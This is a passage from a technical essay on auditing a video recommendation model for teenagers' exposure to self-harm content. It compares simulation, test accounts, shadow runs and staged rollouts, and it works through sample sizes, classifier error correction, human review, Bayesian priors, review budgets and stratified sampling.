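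In *OmniSimulator* (2026), Chen, Xu and colleagues trained small models on 9,881 examples of real behaviour from another 200 Kuaishou users. The training raised one model's average score by 34% and reduced the overstated engagement. A platform could also train simulators on its teenage users' records, though it would need enough records from distressed teenagers and strict privacy controls.

Simulators are better at comparing designs than at predicting what individuals will do. In *Beyond Offline A/B Testing*, Bougie, Marconi and colleagues (2026) checked their simulator against 55 past experiments on a food recommendation platform, and its results tracked the real ones more closely than earlier simulators' results did. They compared the number of pages people visited, which doesn't measure rare harm. In one test in *AlignUSER* (2026), general language models and earlier simulators predicted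 an individual shopper's exact next action only 8% to 23% of the time.

In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026), 13,835 simulated users browsed feeds of real posts from X. Adding news to the feeds raised engagement with news, as it had in an earlier study of people. But the system drew each feed at random, so it didn't respond to what the users did. The researchers also excluded 1,165 simulated users who never liked, commented, reposted or followed. An audit for self-harm videos would have to keep such users, because a teenager can watch dozens of these videos without tapping anything.

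Long simulations are the most useful in principle, because harm from feedback takes time to develop, but they are the least reliable. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) studied simulated people who read others' messages and then revised their opinions. The simulations matched real people only when they started from realistic opinions, and they got steadily worse as the starting opinions became less realistic. Errors can therefore build up in a simulated feed, because each round starts from the opinions the previous round produced.

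Simulator settings can also have side effects. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* (2026) reports that a trait meant to control only how long a simulated user browses also changed what that user preferred. An auditor who made simulated teenagers more active to test heavy use might blame the ranking model for a change that came from the simulator. Simulation is therefore useful for finding sequences to test by other means, but it is weak evidence that a model meets a limit.

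### Running test accounts on a private copy

Recommendations to test accounts on a private copy of the app go through the same filters and final reordering as recommendations to real users. The platform has to install the new model there with a realistic stock of videos, and let the auditor create accounts, reset them and record everything the accounts receive. The studies below used live apps, but an auditor could run the same designs on a private copy.

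*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023; published in *PNAS* in 2024) has the best design for comparing two models. The researchers wanted to know whether YouTube pushed people towards partisan videos or whether people chose them anyway. They selected 125 viewing histories from the browsing records of 87,988 Americans, and deliberately included many from heavy viewers of far-right videos, who are rare.

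For each real person's viewing history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about each account. One account then watched the next 60 videos in that history. The other three followed simple rules, such as always playing the top recommendation. The researchers collected 1,304 sequences of 120 videos each. On average, the accounts that followed the recommendations watched videos that were less partisan than those the real person had watched, and the gap was largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos.

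An auditor could adapt this design by giving two accounts the same history, then connecting one to the old ranking model and the other to the new one. Any consistent difference between their feeds would come from the change in model. The YouTube result itself doesn't apply to self-harm videos on a teenage feed.

How an account behaves after its first session can matter more than what it searches for. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) ran 30 new TikTok accounts for a week in January 2026. Half first searched for phrases expressing distress, and half for help. After that, some accounts watched mental health videos for an extra 25 seconds, some skipped them, and some watched every video for about 7 seconds.

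On the first day, all the groups received similar amounts of mental health content. Over the week, it averaged about 45% of the feed for accounts that lingered on it, 16–20% for those that watched everything briefly, and 11–13% for those that skipped it. Some of it was potentially harmful, including videos about suicide and self-harm, and even accounts that had searched for help received such content. The study doesn't give the accounts' ages, and its automated labels for harmful videos were only moderately accurate. Still, the growing gap is good evidence that an account's viewing behavior affected its later recommendations, which a one-day test would have missed.

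For *Auditing Exposure to Harmful Content on TikTok using Multimodal Language Models*, Saffari and Pierri (2026) created accounts for users aged 13, 16, 19 and 40 in France, Italy and Sweden, with three for each combination of age and country. They collected 36,971 videos between December 2025 and April 2026, and a language model labelled a sample of them using 13 categories of harm. When the accounts only scrolled, the model labelled 24–28% of the videos shown to 13-year-olds as harmful. It labelled 35–56% of the results as harmful when the accounts searched for risky keywords, but the feed soon went back to roughly what it had been before the searches.

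These percentages can't be compared with a limit of 1 in 100,000 for encouragement of self-harm, because the largest category was sexually suggestive content and self-harm wasn't among the search topics. The labels were also uncertain, with agreement with human reviewers at 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Saffari and Pierri treat their results as an upper bound on what TikTok can serve under simple engagement rules, but the results may well be too low for a distressed teenager. Their accounts paused for only half a second to a second between scrolls, which gave TikTok little viewing time to learn from. That may also explain why the feeds recovered so quickly after a search, while in the study by Jamie and colleagues, the accounts that lingered kept receiving similar content.

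Evidence on whether minors see more harmful videos than adults is mixed. *Protecting Young Users on Social Media* (Eltaher, Miralles-Pechuán and colleagues, 2025) found that 15% of the YouTube videos shown to a 13-year-old's account were harmful, against 8.17% for an 18-year-old's. The study used only one account for each combination of platform, age and behaviour, so chance differences between two accounts could explain much of the gap. *Towards an Automated Framework to Audit Youth Safety on TikTok* (Xue, Corso and colleagues, 2025) found little difference between youth and adult accounts. Solarova and colleagues warn that seemingly small choices, such as an account's settings or the length of a session, can change an audit's conclusions, and some TikTok audits have failed to replicate.

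Basing test accounts on real teenagers would make those choices less arbitrary. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026) surveyed teenagers, then built accounts to match. Over six months, it collected 186,727 videos from the Chinese apps Douyin and Kwai. Its automated classifier wrongly flagged 3.43% of harmless videos. If only 1 in 100,000 videos were harmful, that error rate would produce about 3,430 false alarms for every harmful video, so people would still have to check the flagged videos.

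An auditor with a private copy can restore an account to the same point and run the next week a hundred times, which is impossible on a live app. But a private copy is usually frozen. Nobody uploads new clips, no crowd makes one popular, and the model doesn't retrain on what millions of teenagers watch. Test accounts can therefore reveal how viewing and recommendations affect each other within one account, but will mostly miss how they do so across the platform. The platform might also recognise the accounts and treat them differently.

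### Running the new model silently

In a silent run, often called shadow mode, the platform sends each live request to both the old model and the new one. The user sees only the old model's videos, while the platform stores the new model's choices. The platform needs enough computing power to run both models at once, and it has to send the new model's choices through the same filters as the old one's.

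On the platform in the running example, a silent run would produce 2 billion recommendations a day without showing any of them to a child. It would cover the clips uploaded that morning and every teenage account, including the few most at risk, which a sample of test accounts could easily miss. A silent run is therefore the best way to estimate the overall rate among the four methods that expose nobody.

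It is less reliable for measuring repeated exposure. Feeds normally leave out videos the user has already seen, but the teenager never sees the new model's choices, so those videos stay eligible. The new model might pick the same harmful clip 30 times for one account, and the auditor would count 30 exposures when the teenager would have had one. The platform can prevent this by keeping a separate list of the videos the new model would already have shown.

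A silent run can also make a model look too safe. Suppose the new model recommends self-harm videos at a rate of 1 in 1,000 to a teenager who has just lingered on five sad videos in a row, and the old model spaces sad videos out so that teenagers almost never see five in a row. The silent run would rarely test the new model on such a sequence, but after launch the new model would create those sequences itself. Like a one-day test, a silent run measures only the new model's first response to a feed that the old model has shaped.

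### Releasing to a small share of users

In a staged rollout, the platform gives the new model to perhaps 1% of its teenage users and widens the release only if measured harm stays within limits. The auditor can then observe how real teenagers respond to its recommendations, feedback that the other methods leave out or only imitate. This also makes a staged rollout an experiment on people, which researchers who build simulators often give as a reason to avoid live tests. Bougie and colleagues mention ethical concerns about giving users a worse service, and *From Tokens to Agents* (2026) notes that real-world experiments risk harming users.

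Consent is the hardest problem. A platform that relies on its terms of service hasn't told a 14-year-old that this week's feed may contain more self-harm videos than last week's. Asking teenagers and their parents for consent would be fairer, but it would weaken the evidence, because a teenager who is hiding their distress from their parents is unlikely to volunteer. Tests on adult volunteers could reveal broken filters or missing labels, but not what the model learns to show a 13-year-old. Ofcom's demand that platforms stop testing products on children may rule out this method for minors in the UK.

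Where the law allows a staged rollout to minors, the platform should wait until the last stage to include accounts that often watch sad videos. The earlier stages will then lack the accounts most likely to reveal the harm, so the auditor must already have tested the model on accounts that imitate them.

The platform also needs stopping rules that it can't relax once the results come in. Suppose it releases the model to 100,000 teenagers for a week. The repeat-exposure limit of 1 account in 10,000 would allow ten of them to receive five or more harmful videos. If the platform can find all such accounts, the rules might be:

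- Widen the release only if there are four or fewer after a full week. With five, the 95% upper bound on the true rate would be just above the limit.
- Withdraw the model on the day the count reaches 16. A model exactly at the limit would reach 16 within the week only about 5% of the time.
- Withdraw it at once if any account receives 20 or more harmful videos.

If the count is between 5 and 15, the auditor, not the product team, decides whether to keep the release at 1% or end it. The count has to include more than user reports, since many teenagers won't report what they see.

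Withdrawing the model doesn't undo its effects, because the old model would use a viewing history that the new one had shaped and could go on recommending similar videos. Jamie and colleagues concluded that even one day's searches had a lasting effect on feeds without further engagement. The platform should therefore restore each teenager's earlier profile and offer support to those who received many harmful videos.

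Defenders of staged rollouts argue that releasing a model to everyone at once is also an experiment, but larger and without a control group. If a faulty model had a harm rate of 1 in 10,000 and the platform took a week to notice, a full release would deliver 1.4 million harmful impressions, while a 1% release would deliver 14,000. A platform that has decided to launch should therefore do so in stages. But it could also wait until the model has passed tests that expose nobody, and the defenders' argument doesn't justify using teenagers to find faults that test accounts could have found. A staged rollout is defensible only after the model has passed those tests.

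A small release can still miss harm. If the new model harms 1,000 of the 10 million accounts, only about ten of them will be in a random 1% sample, and fewer if the platform has left out the most vulnerable users. The release also shows little of the feedback across the platform, because the other 99% of users still shape which videos become popular. A clip that spreads among the 1% may also become popular enough to reach the comparison group's feeds, which would make the two models look more alike than they are.

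### Choosing among the five

Degeling, Meßmer and Hohlfeld (2023) note in *Auditing Recommender Systems. An Overview Of Existing Audits* that not every method can measure every risk. For the ranking model in the running example, the best test of the overall limit is a silent run, and the best test for repeated exposure uses test accounts that linger on sad videos. Auditors can use simulation to find longer sequences for the test accounts to try, and a staged rollout should come last.

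| Method | What the platform must provide | Main bias | Feedback it can capture | Best use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Past requests, user histories and videos as they stood; probabilities if weighting | Deleted videos are missing, and weighted estimates miss items never shown | None | Quick comparison of several models |
| Simulated users | Access to the model, a stock of videos, real records for comparison | Users are too active and too alike | Both kinds in principle, but errors build up | Finding sequences to test by other means |
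| Test accounts on a private copy | A full working copy of the app, with accounts the auditor can reset | Results depend on how the accounts behave, and the copy is frozen | Within an account | Repeated exposure, and old and new models with the same history |
| Silent running | Computing power for two models, the same filters for both, and a separate list of videos "seen" | The old model has shaped every user's history | Almost none | The overall harm rate on current videos and real accounts |
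| Staged rollout | A limited release, daily counts of harm, and a way to restore the old model and profiles | Volunteers or exclusions make the sample unrepresentative | Within an account, and a little across the platform | First step of a launch, after the model has passed the other tests |

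## How many recommendations must be checked

A silent run can supply 2 billion recommendations a day, far more than anyone can judge. The number that reviewers judge determines the lowest harm rate the audit can rule out.

### When reviewers find nothing

If each recommendation has the same independent chance $p$ of being harmful, $n$ of them are all harmless with probability $(1-p)^n$. The upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that probability falls to 5%:

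$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It gives the 300,000 checks with no harmful output needed to rule out a rate of 1 in 100,000, and Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles without a death.

Surgeons have used the rule to question claims of perfect safety. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) applied it to published series of keyhole operations on the appendix and gall bladder. No series reported a major blood vessel injury that led to death or the loss of a limb. Depending on the series, the results were still compatible with a rate of 4 in 1,000, or even 12 in 100.

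A model above the limit has less than a 5% chance of passing the test, but a model that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95% chance of being within the limit. That chance also depends on how likely the model was to be within the limit before it was tested.

### When they find one or two

A few harmful recommendations don't have to mean failure if the test is large enough. If reviewers find $x$ harmful recommendations among $n$, the upper bound is the $p$ that solves

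$$\sum_{k=0}^{x}\frac{e^{-np}(np)^k}{k!}=0.05$$

The left side is the chance of finding $x$ or fewer under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events. Setting $x=0$ gives the rule of three again.

| Harmful cases found | Upper bound | Recommendations needed for a limit of 1 in 100,000 | Accounts needed for a limit of 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 300,000 | 30,000 |
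| 1 | 4.74/n | 474,000 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 630,000 | 63,000 |
| 12 | 19.44/n | 1.94 million | 194,000 |

The smallest test, which requires 300,000 recommendations with none harmful, is the cheapest, but it fails many good models. A model with a true rate of 1 in 200,000, half the limit, would produce 1.5 harmful recommendations on average in this test and has only a 22% chance of passing. If reviewers judge 1.94 million recommendations and the auditor allows up to 12 harmful ones, the same model passes 82% of the time, while a model at the limit still passes only 5% of the time. A platform that is confident in its model may therefore prefer to pay for the larger test.

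The auditor has to choose the number of checks in advance. Suppose they plan 300,000 checks, find one harmful recommendation, and extend the audit to a total of 474,000 in the hope of finding no more. Under this improvised plan, a model whose rate of harmful recommendations is exactly at the limit passes about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%.

For the repeat-exposure limit, the auditor has to follow about 30,000 accounts for a week and find none that receives five or more harmful videos. Those accounts would receive 42 million videos, and judging every impression separately, at 30 seconds each, would take 350,000 hours.

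Reviewers need to label a video only once, however many feeds it appears in, if they can recognise the harm from the video alone. In the sessions that included searches, Saffari and Pierri's 36 TikTok accounts were shown 22,878 different videos a total of 47,674 times. The overlap among 30,000 accounts should be much greater. But if a lawful video harms only some viewers, reviewers have to judge it separately for each user who is shown it.

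### Many impressions from one account

Harmful videos tend to cluster in a few feeds, so 200 impressions from one account are weaker evidence than one impression from each of 200 accounts. The design effect measures how much clustering inflates the sample:

$$D=1+(m-1)r$$

Here $m$ is the number of impressions judged per account, and $r$ measures how alike impressions from the same account are, from 0 (no more alike than impressions from different accounts) to 1 (each account's impressions are all harmful or all harmless). For a rare harm, $r$ is roughly the chance that a second impression from an account is harmful, given that the first one was. If $r$ is 0.05 and all affected feeds have a similar share of harmful videos, that share is about 1 in 20. At an overall rate of 1 in 100,000, 2,000 of the platform's 10 million accounts would be affected.

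With 200 impressions per account, the design effect is $1+199\times0.05=10.95$. The 300,000 clean checks become about 3.3 million, from some 16,400 accounts. Judging fewer impressions per account reduces the total:

| Impressions judged per account | Design effect | Impressions needed | Accounts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 300,000 | 300,000 |
| 10 | 1.45 | 435,000 | 43,500 |
| 50 | 3.45 | 1.04 million | 20,700 |
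| 200 | 10.95 | 3.3 million | 16,400 |

Recommendations take less effort to generate than to judge, so an auditor who wants only the overall rate should use many accounts and judge a few impressions from each. With a silent run, the auditor can take one random impression from each of 300,000 teenagers, and clustering within accounts no longer matters. But the auditor can't measure repeated exposure from one impression per account.

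As $r$ grows, the strength of the evidence depends more on the number of accounts and less on the number of impressions from each. At $r=0.5$, with 200 impressions per account, the auditor needs about 30 million impressions from 151,000 accounts. At $r=1$, each account's impressions are either all harmful or all harmless, so impressions after the first add no information and the auditor needs 300,000 accounts. A report that a platform tested "2 million recommendations" is therefore incomplete without the number of accounts. If the recommendations came from 10,000 accounts and $r$ was 0.05, they were equivalent to about 183,000 independent checks, fewer than the 300,000 required.

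The auditor can't estimate $r$ from a clean test, because it contains no harmful impressions to compare. They can estimate it from labelled logs of the current model, or show how the result changes under several values. Published audits are little help in choosing a value. Saffari and Pierri recalculated their margins of error for the sessions with searches by resampling whole accounts first and then videos. Most margins hardly changed, and the most affected became 1.85 times as wide. But they had only three accounts in each group, all programmed to behave alike, and the harms they counted were common.

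### Classifier errors

A classifier could label millions of videos, but when harm is this rare, its false alarms far outnumber the harmful videos. A million recommendations with a harm rate of 1 in 100,000 contain 10 harmful ones. A classifier that catches 90% of harmful videos finds 9 of them. If it also flags 1% of harmless videos, it adds about 10,000 false alarms. The share of videos it flags is then about a thousand times the true harm rate.

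If the error rates are known, the auditor can correct for them. Let $q$ be the share of recommendations the classifier flags, $s$ its sensitivity and $f$ its false positive rate. Flagged videos are either harmful ones caught or harmless ones flagged by mistake, so

$$q=sp+f(1-p)\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=\frac{q-f}{s-f}$$

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which epidemiologists use to correct for imperfect medical tests. In *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) apply it to a survey in which 12 of 225 pregnant participants, or 5.3%, tested positive for HIV. Correcting for the test's sensitivity of 94.1% and false positive rate of 3.1% gave a prevalence of 2.4%. The standard error was 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate. About four-fifths of the variance came from uncertainty about the false positive rate, which was estimated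 from only 32 people known not to have HIV.

For a harm of 1 in 100,000, the correction is unworkable with a 1% false positive rate. If the auditor assumes a false positive rate of 1%, the corrected estimate of harm is 1 in 8,200, about twelve times the truth, when the actual false positive rate is 1.01%, and negative when it is 0.99%. To estimate the harm rate to within half the limit, the auditor would have to measure the false positive rate on about 1.9 billion harmless videos.

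*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a daily measurement system at Pinterest in which a language model labels a sample of what users saw. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a prevalence of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. They therefore tune their prompts mainly to avoid false positives, and they treat a sudden rise in measured harm as suspect until experts have checked the videos behind it.

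### Sending flagged videos to people

The auditor can avoid most of this problem by having people review every flagged video and counting only the ones they confirm. False alarms then take time to review but don't inflate the harm rate. If reviewers confirm no cases among $n$ recommendations, the upper bound on the harm rate is $3/(sn)$, where $s$ is the classifier's sensitivity, because the classifier may have missed some harmful videos. With 90% sensitivity, the auditor needs about 333,000 recommendations to get the same bound as judging 300,000 by hand. The classifier flags about 3,300 of them, which take 28 hours to review, compared with 2,500 hours for judging all 300,000 by hand.

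This saving depends on the classifier's sensitivity. If the classifier caught 54 of 60 known self-harm videos, its measured sensitivity would be 90%, but the true figure could be as low as about 81%. At 81%, the auditor would need 370,000 recommendations. The known videos may also be easier for the classifier to detect than the coded clips in real feeds. Having people check the unflagged videos for misses would cancel the saving, because ruling out a rate of 1 in 100,000 among them takes 300,000 checks that find no harmful videos, as many as an audit without the classifier would need.

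Published results suggest that catching 90% of harmful videos while wrongly flagging only 1% of harmless ones is ambitious. In a test on 290 videos with agreed human labels, Saffari and Pierri's best classifier caught 52 of 100 harmful videos and wrongly flagged 24 of 190 harmless ones. With those error rates, the auditor would need about 577,000 recommendations and 600 hours of human review, which is still less than a quarter of the work of judging everything by hand. Their classifier covered many kinds of harm, though, and one built for self-harm alone might do better or worse.

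Their classifier also refused to label about 1.1% of videos because of its provider's safety filters. Where the researchers could link refusals to a search topic, nudity had the highest rate. The overall 1.1% refusal rate is 1,100 times the overall limit in the running example, so dropping the refused videos could remove every harmful video from the sample. The auditor must therefore send them to people too.

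### When reviewers make mistakes or disagree

People make fewer mistakes than these classifiers, but still too many for a rare harm. In *AI vs. Human Moderators*, Levi, Levi and colleagues (2025) compared language models with professional reviewers on 1,500 videos that advertisers might want to avoid, such as those showing drugs or injuries. The human reviewers caught 97% of the risky videos, and 98% of the videos they flagged were risky. These figures imply that they wrongly flagged about 2% of the 677 safe videos. Most videos in an ordinary feed are easier to judge, but even one false alarm per 100,000 harmless videos would double the measured rate of a harm that occurs in 1 in 100,000 videos.

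Several reviewers can outvote one person's mistake. If three reviewers each wrongly flag 1 harmless video in 1,000, and their mistakes are independent, a majority will wrongly flag only 3 in a million. If each catches 90% of harmful videos, a majority will catch 97%. Requiring all three to agree would catch only 73%. Dobi and colleagues found smaller gains in practice. Compared with a single reviewer, a majority of three lowered the false positive rate by 1.9 percentage points for one policy and 1.3 for another, and raised the share of violations caught by about 3 percentage points.

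The gains are smaller because reviewers tend to misjudge the same videos, which are also the ones a classifier is likely to flag. *From Alarms to Probabilities*, a study of human checks on alarms from industrial machines, reports a false positive rate of 58% in a blind test on the hardest cases and assumes 5% to 10% for clearer ones. The auditor should therefore measure reviewers' errors on flagged videos like those the reviewers will judge, not on an easy training set.

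Two people can label the same video differently without either making a mistake. For each of the three countries in Saffari and Pierri's study, a pair of native speakers labelled 100 videos using the same written categories. The pairs agreed on whether a video was harmful for 80.3% of the 300 videos and settled the other 59 by discussion.

In a test for rare harm, one disputed case can decide whether a model passes. Suppose reviewers judge 474,000 recommendations and agree that one is harmful but split over another. Counting only the first gives an upper bound on the harm rate of 1 in 100,000, and the model just passes. Counting both raises the bound to 1 in 75,000, and the model fails. The tie-breaking rule determines which result counts, but the auditor should publish both so that readers can see how the rule affects the outcome.

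### Comparing two versions

It takes more evidence to show that one model is worse than another than to show that one is below a limit, because chance affects both counts. For harm rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, the number of independent impressions needed from each version is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,(p_1+p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when the versions are equally harmful, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance (the test's power) of detecting a real difference of the chosen size. Detecting a doubling from 1 to 2 in 100,000 takes about 2.4 million impressions per version. Reviewers would expect to find about 24 harmful recommendations from the old model and 47 from the new. If they judged 200 impressions per account and $r$ was 0.05, each version would need about 26 million impressions.

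Detecting a 5% increase in such a rare harm would take about 640 million impressions per version, so hardly any audit could check a platform's promise that its new model is "at most 5% worse."

Sending identical requests to the old and new models reduces the number of videos reviewers must judge. When both models recommend the same video to the same user, the harm is the same, so reviewers need to judge only the pairs of videos that differ. A doubling of harmful recommendations is easiest to detect if the new model keeps all the old model's harmful recommendations and adds as many again. In that case, about 790,000 paired requests would give an 80% chance of detecting the doubling. If the models agreed on 80% of those requests, reviewers would have to judge about 316,000 videos.

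Comparing upper bounds instead of counts can be misleading. Suppose reviewers found 15 harmful recommendations in 3 million from the old model, and none in 300,000 from the new one. The upper bound is 1 in 130,000 for the old model and 1 in 100,000 for the new one, so the new model looks worse only because its test was smaller. According to *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed*, a critique of the rule of three, using the rule to compare options can lead to incoherent assessments.

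Even for common content, labelled samples can miss small changes. In *Calibrate Globally, Measure Everywhere*, Xu, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) describe a Pinterest experiment in which a category made up 3.83% of impressions in one group of users and 3.67% in the other. They couldn't distinguish that difference from chance using one labelled sample from each group. Instead, they took an existing classifier's scores for every item and used a shared labelled sample to estimate what proportion of items at each score level belongs to the category. They then applied those proportions to each group's full logs. The daily estimates showed a consistent relative drop of about 4%.

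The score-based method suits a platform that runs hundreds of experiments, but relying on it as the main evidence about self-harm videos would be risky. In another experiment, Pinterest filtered out items with high scores for two categories. The method estimated that prevalence had fallen by 27% and 36%, while direct labelling gave 19% and 24%. A coded self-harm clip with a low score would hardly affect the estimate, however often the new model recommended it.

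### What prior evidence can contribute

The calculations so far leave out what the auditor knew before the test. A Bayesian analysis begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible harm rate, and updates it with the results. One convenient kind of prior is equivalent to $n_0$ earlier clean checks, so after $n$ more clean checks the upper bound is about $3/(n_0+n)$. Given the prior, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is below this bound.

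Suppose an earlier version of the ranking model passed 200,000 clean checks. An auditor who considers that evidence fully relevant needs only 100,000 more for the new model. An auditor who thinks the new model is quite different might give the old checks a quarter of their weight, counting them as 50,000, and require 250,000 more. The auditor can't choose the weight by calculation alone and has to justify it by what changed in the model, the videos and the users.

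An unjustified prior can decide the result. If the prior is equivalent to 300,000 clean checks, the model passes before anyone has tested it. A stronger prior can even override bad results. Suppose the platform persuades the auditor to accept a prior equivalent to 1 million clean checks, and reviewers then find three harmful recommendations in 100,000, three times the permitted rate. The upper bound on the harmful rate is about 1 in 13,000 from the test alone, but about 1 in 142,000 with the prior, so the model passes. Yet if the true rate were 1 in a million, the prior's average, a result this bad would occur only about once in 6,500 tests, so the sensible conclusion is that the prior was wrong.

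Priors meant to express no knowledge of the rate can require different numbers of checks. A flat prior, which treats all rates as equally likely, requires about 300,000 clean checks. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, puts more weight on rates near zero and requires about 192,000. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* also points out that such priors give conflicting results, and argues that it is "better to be candid than conservative" and use all the available information.

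Using prior information is reasonable for someone making their own decision. In an audit, however, the platform supplies much of that information and benefits if it looks favourable. The pass-or-fail decision should therefore rest on the new test alone, unless the auditor has justified a prior in writing before seeing any results. The auditor can also report a Bayesian analysis that includes at least one sceptical prior, so that readers can see whether the conclusion depends on the choice of prior.

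### What different budgets can buy

Human review of the 1,500 videos in Levi and colleagues' study cost $974, or about 65 cents a video. The cheapest language model cost $25, or less than 2 cents a video. Saffari and Pierri paid about half a cent per label. Dobi and colleagues report that labels from a language model at Pinterest cost about 95% less than human ones.

The table below assumes that each classifier label costs 2 cents and that the classifier has 90% sensitivity and a 1% false positive rate. Three people review each flagged video, which adds 2 cents per recommendation, for a total of 4 cents. This total excludes the cost of running the models and building the test.

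The false positive rate matters more to the budget than the price of the classifier. In Levi and colleagues' study, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, one of the cheap models, wrongly flagged about 17% of the safe videos, judging by its published precision and recall. At that rate, having three people review each flagged video would raise the total cost to about 35 cents per recommendation. The study's videos were deliberately drawn from sensitive categories, and its models are now old, so a current model would probably raise fewer false alarms on an ordinary feed.

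For accounts, the table assumes that each video appears in the test feeds 20 times on average and that reviewers label it once. A classifier with 90% sensitivity would miss at least one of five harmful videos 41% of the time, so the auditor counts an account as over the limit when reviewers confirm four of them.

Each figure is for an auditor who spends the whole budget on that one claim and uses independent impressions or accounts. The first three columns of results also require that reviewers confirm no harmful impressions or heavily exposed accounts. Testing the overall limit in the running example would then cost about $195,000 with people alone and $13,000 with a classifier. Testing the repeat-exposure limit would cost about $92,000.

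| Budget | Harm rate ruled out, people judging everything | Harm rate ruled out, classifier then people | Share of accounts with five or more harmful videos in a week ruled out, classifier then people | Smallest increase from 1 in 100,000 usually detected between two versions, classifier then people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10,000 | 1 in 5,100 | 1 in 75,000 | 1 in 1,100 | About 10 times |
| $100,000 | 1 in 51,000 | 1 in 750,000 | 1 in 11,000 | 2.6 times |
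| $250,000 | 1 in 130,000 | 1 in 1.9 million | 1 in 27,000 | 1.9 times |
| $1 million | 1 in 510,000 | 1 in 7.5 million | 1 in 110,000 | 1.4 times |

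## Directing tests towards likely harm

In a test of the overall limit, most of the 300,000 recommendations that reviewers judge will be harmless, such as football clips, recipes and pet videos. An auditor who suspects that self-harm videos appear in certain places can direct more of the checks there. The auditor may want to find an example of harm or to estimate how often harm occurs, and these two aims need different evidence.

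Suppose an auditor builds 2,000 test accounts that imitate deeply distressed teenagers, and 40 of them receive five or more self-harm videos in a week. This proves that the new ranking model can produce such a feed and gives engineers 40 cases to study. It doesn't mean that 2% of teenagers would get one, because the auditor deliberately chose unusual accounts. The auditor can convert a hit rate into a prevalence only if they know how likely each account or impression was to enter the sample.

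### Sorting impressions by risk

In stratified sampling, the auditor divides the impressions into groups, samples each group separately and combines the results according to the size of the groups:

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h$$

Here $W_h$ is a group's share of all impressions and $\hat p_h$ is the harm rate that reviewers find in it. In the running example, the platform might pick out the 1% of impressions most likely to be harmful, using its own risk scores or the teenager's recent viewing. If that 1% holds 90% of the harm and the overall rate is 1 in 100,000, the groups look like this:

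| Group | Share of impressions | Share of harm | Harm rate | Harmful cases expected in 10,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risky | 1% | 90% | 9 in 10,000 | 9 |
| The rest | 99% | 10% | About 1 in a million | 0.01 |
| Whole feed | 100% | 100% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.1 |

Sorting makes harm much easier to find and improves the estimate. With 300,000 random checks, reviewers would find three harmful impressions on average, and the standard error would be 58% of the true rate. If the auditor moved 70,000 of those checks to the risky group, the standard error would fall to 24%, as low as with 1.8 million random checks.

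Sorting does much less for a guarantee, because nearly all impressions are in the larger group and even a tiny rate of harm there matters. If the auditor allots half of the overall limit to that group, its rate must be below about 1 in 198,000. Showing this takes about 600,000 clean checks, twice as many as the whole test would need without sorting. Even if the auditor knew the risky group was free of harm and allotted the entire limit to the larger group, that group would need 297,000 clean checks.

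The auditor can reach the guarantee with fewer checks only by trusting the sorting by risk. If they accept that the risky 1% always contains at least 90% of the harm, about 3,300 checks in that group that find no harm rule out an overall rate of 1 in 100,000. But uploaders may adopt a code word that the risk scores don't reflect. If the risky group then contained only 30% of the harm, the same result would be compatible with an overall rate of 3 in 100,000, and the auditor would pass a model at three times the limit.

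Testing the sorting on self-harm videos that the platform's classifier has already caught would make it look better than it is. A fairer test uses harmful impressions from a random sample of the current feed. If 1 in 100,000 impressions is harmful, reviewers would need to check about 6 million to find 60. That is feasible for a large platform, since Pinterest's measurement system processes more than a million items a day, according to Dobi and colleagues. However, the new ranking model may put harmful videos in different places than the current one does.

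Sorting accounts instead of impressions involves the same trade-off. If every heavily exposed account belonged to a known group of 500,000 distressed teenagers, 1,500 clean accounts from that group would be as strong evidence as 30,000 from the whole platform. But the test would miss teenagers whose distress doesn't show in their viewing history, because they would be outside the group.

### Weighting each case

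*Preserving Integrity in Online Social Networks* (2020) gives child safety as an example of a severe problem that is too rare for its prevalence to be measured. People can label only a few thousand items, so for violations that make up between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000 items, Torabi and Nimar S. (2020), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Community Standards Violation in Online Social Networks*, recommend reporting an upper bound on prevalence, as Meta does.

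Importance sampling gets more out of those labels. The platform gives each impression its own chance of selection, higher for riskier ones, and the auditor weights each harmful case to cancel the extra chance, much as in a replay:

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{h_i}{N q_i}$$

Here $n$ is the number of checks, $N$ is the number of impressions in the feed, $q_i$ is the chance that a single draw selects impression $i$, and $h_i$ is 1 if the impression is harmful and 0 if not. In a purely random sample, $Nq_i$ is 1 and every case counts once.

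If the auditor draws half of 10,000 checks from the risky 1% of the feed, each impression there is 50 times as likely to be sampled as it would be at random, so the auditor counts each harmful one as a fiftieth of a case. Reviewers would find about 4.5 harmful impressions on average. The raw hit rate, 4.5 in 10,000, is 45 times the true rate of 1 in 100,000, and the weighting corrects the estimate for this difference.

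At Pinterest, an item's chance of selection depends on its views multiplied by a risk score. Dobi and colleagues report that, for the same number of labels, samples selected this way contained 6 to 11 times as many violations as samples selected by views alone. Items without a score get the day's median score, and a small constant in the formula keeps every item's chance above zero, which the weighting requires.

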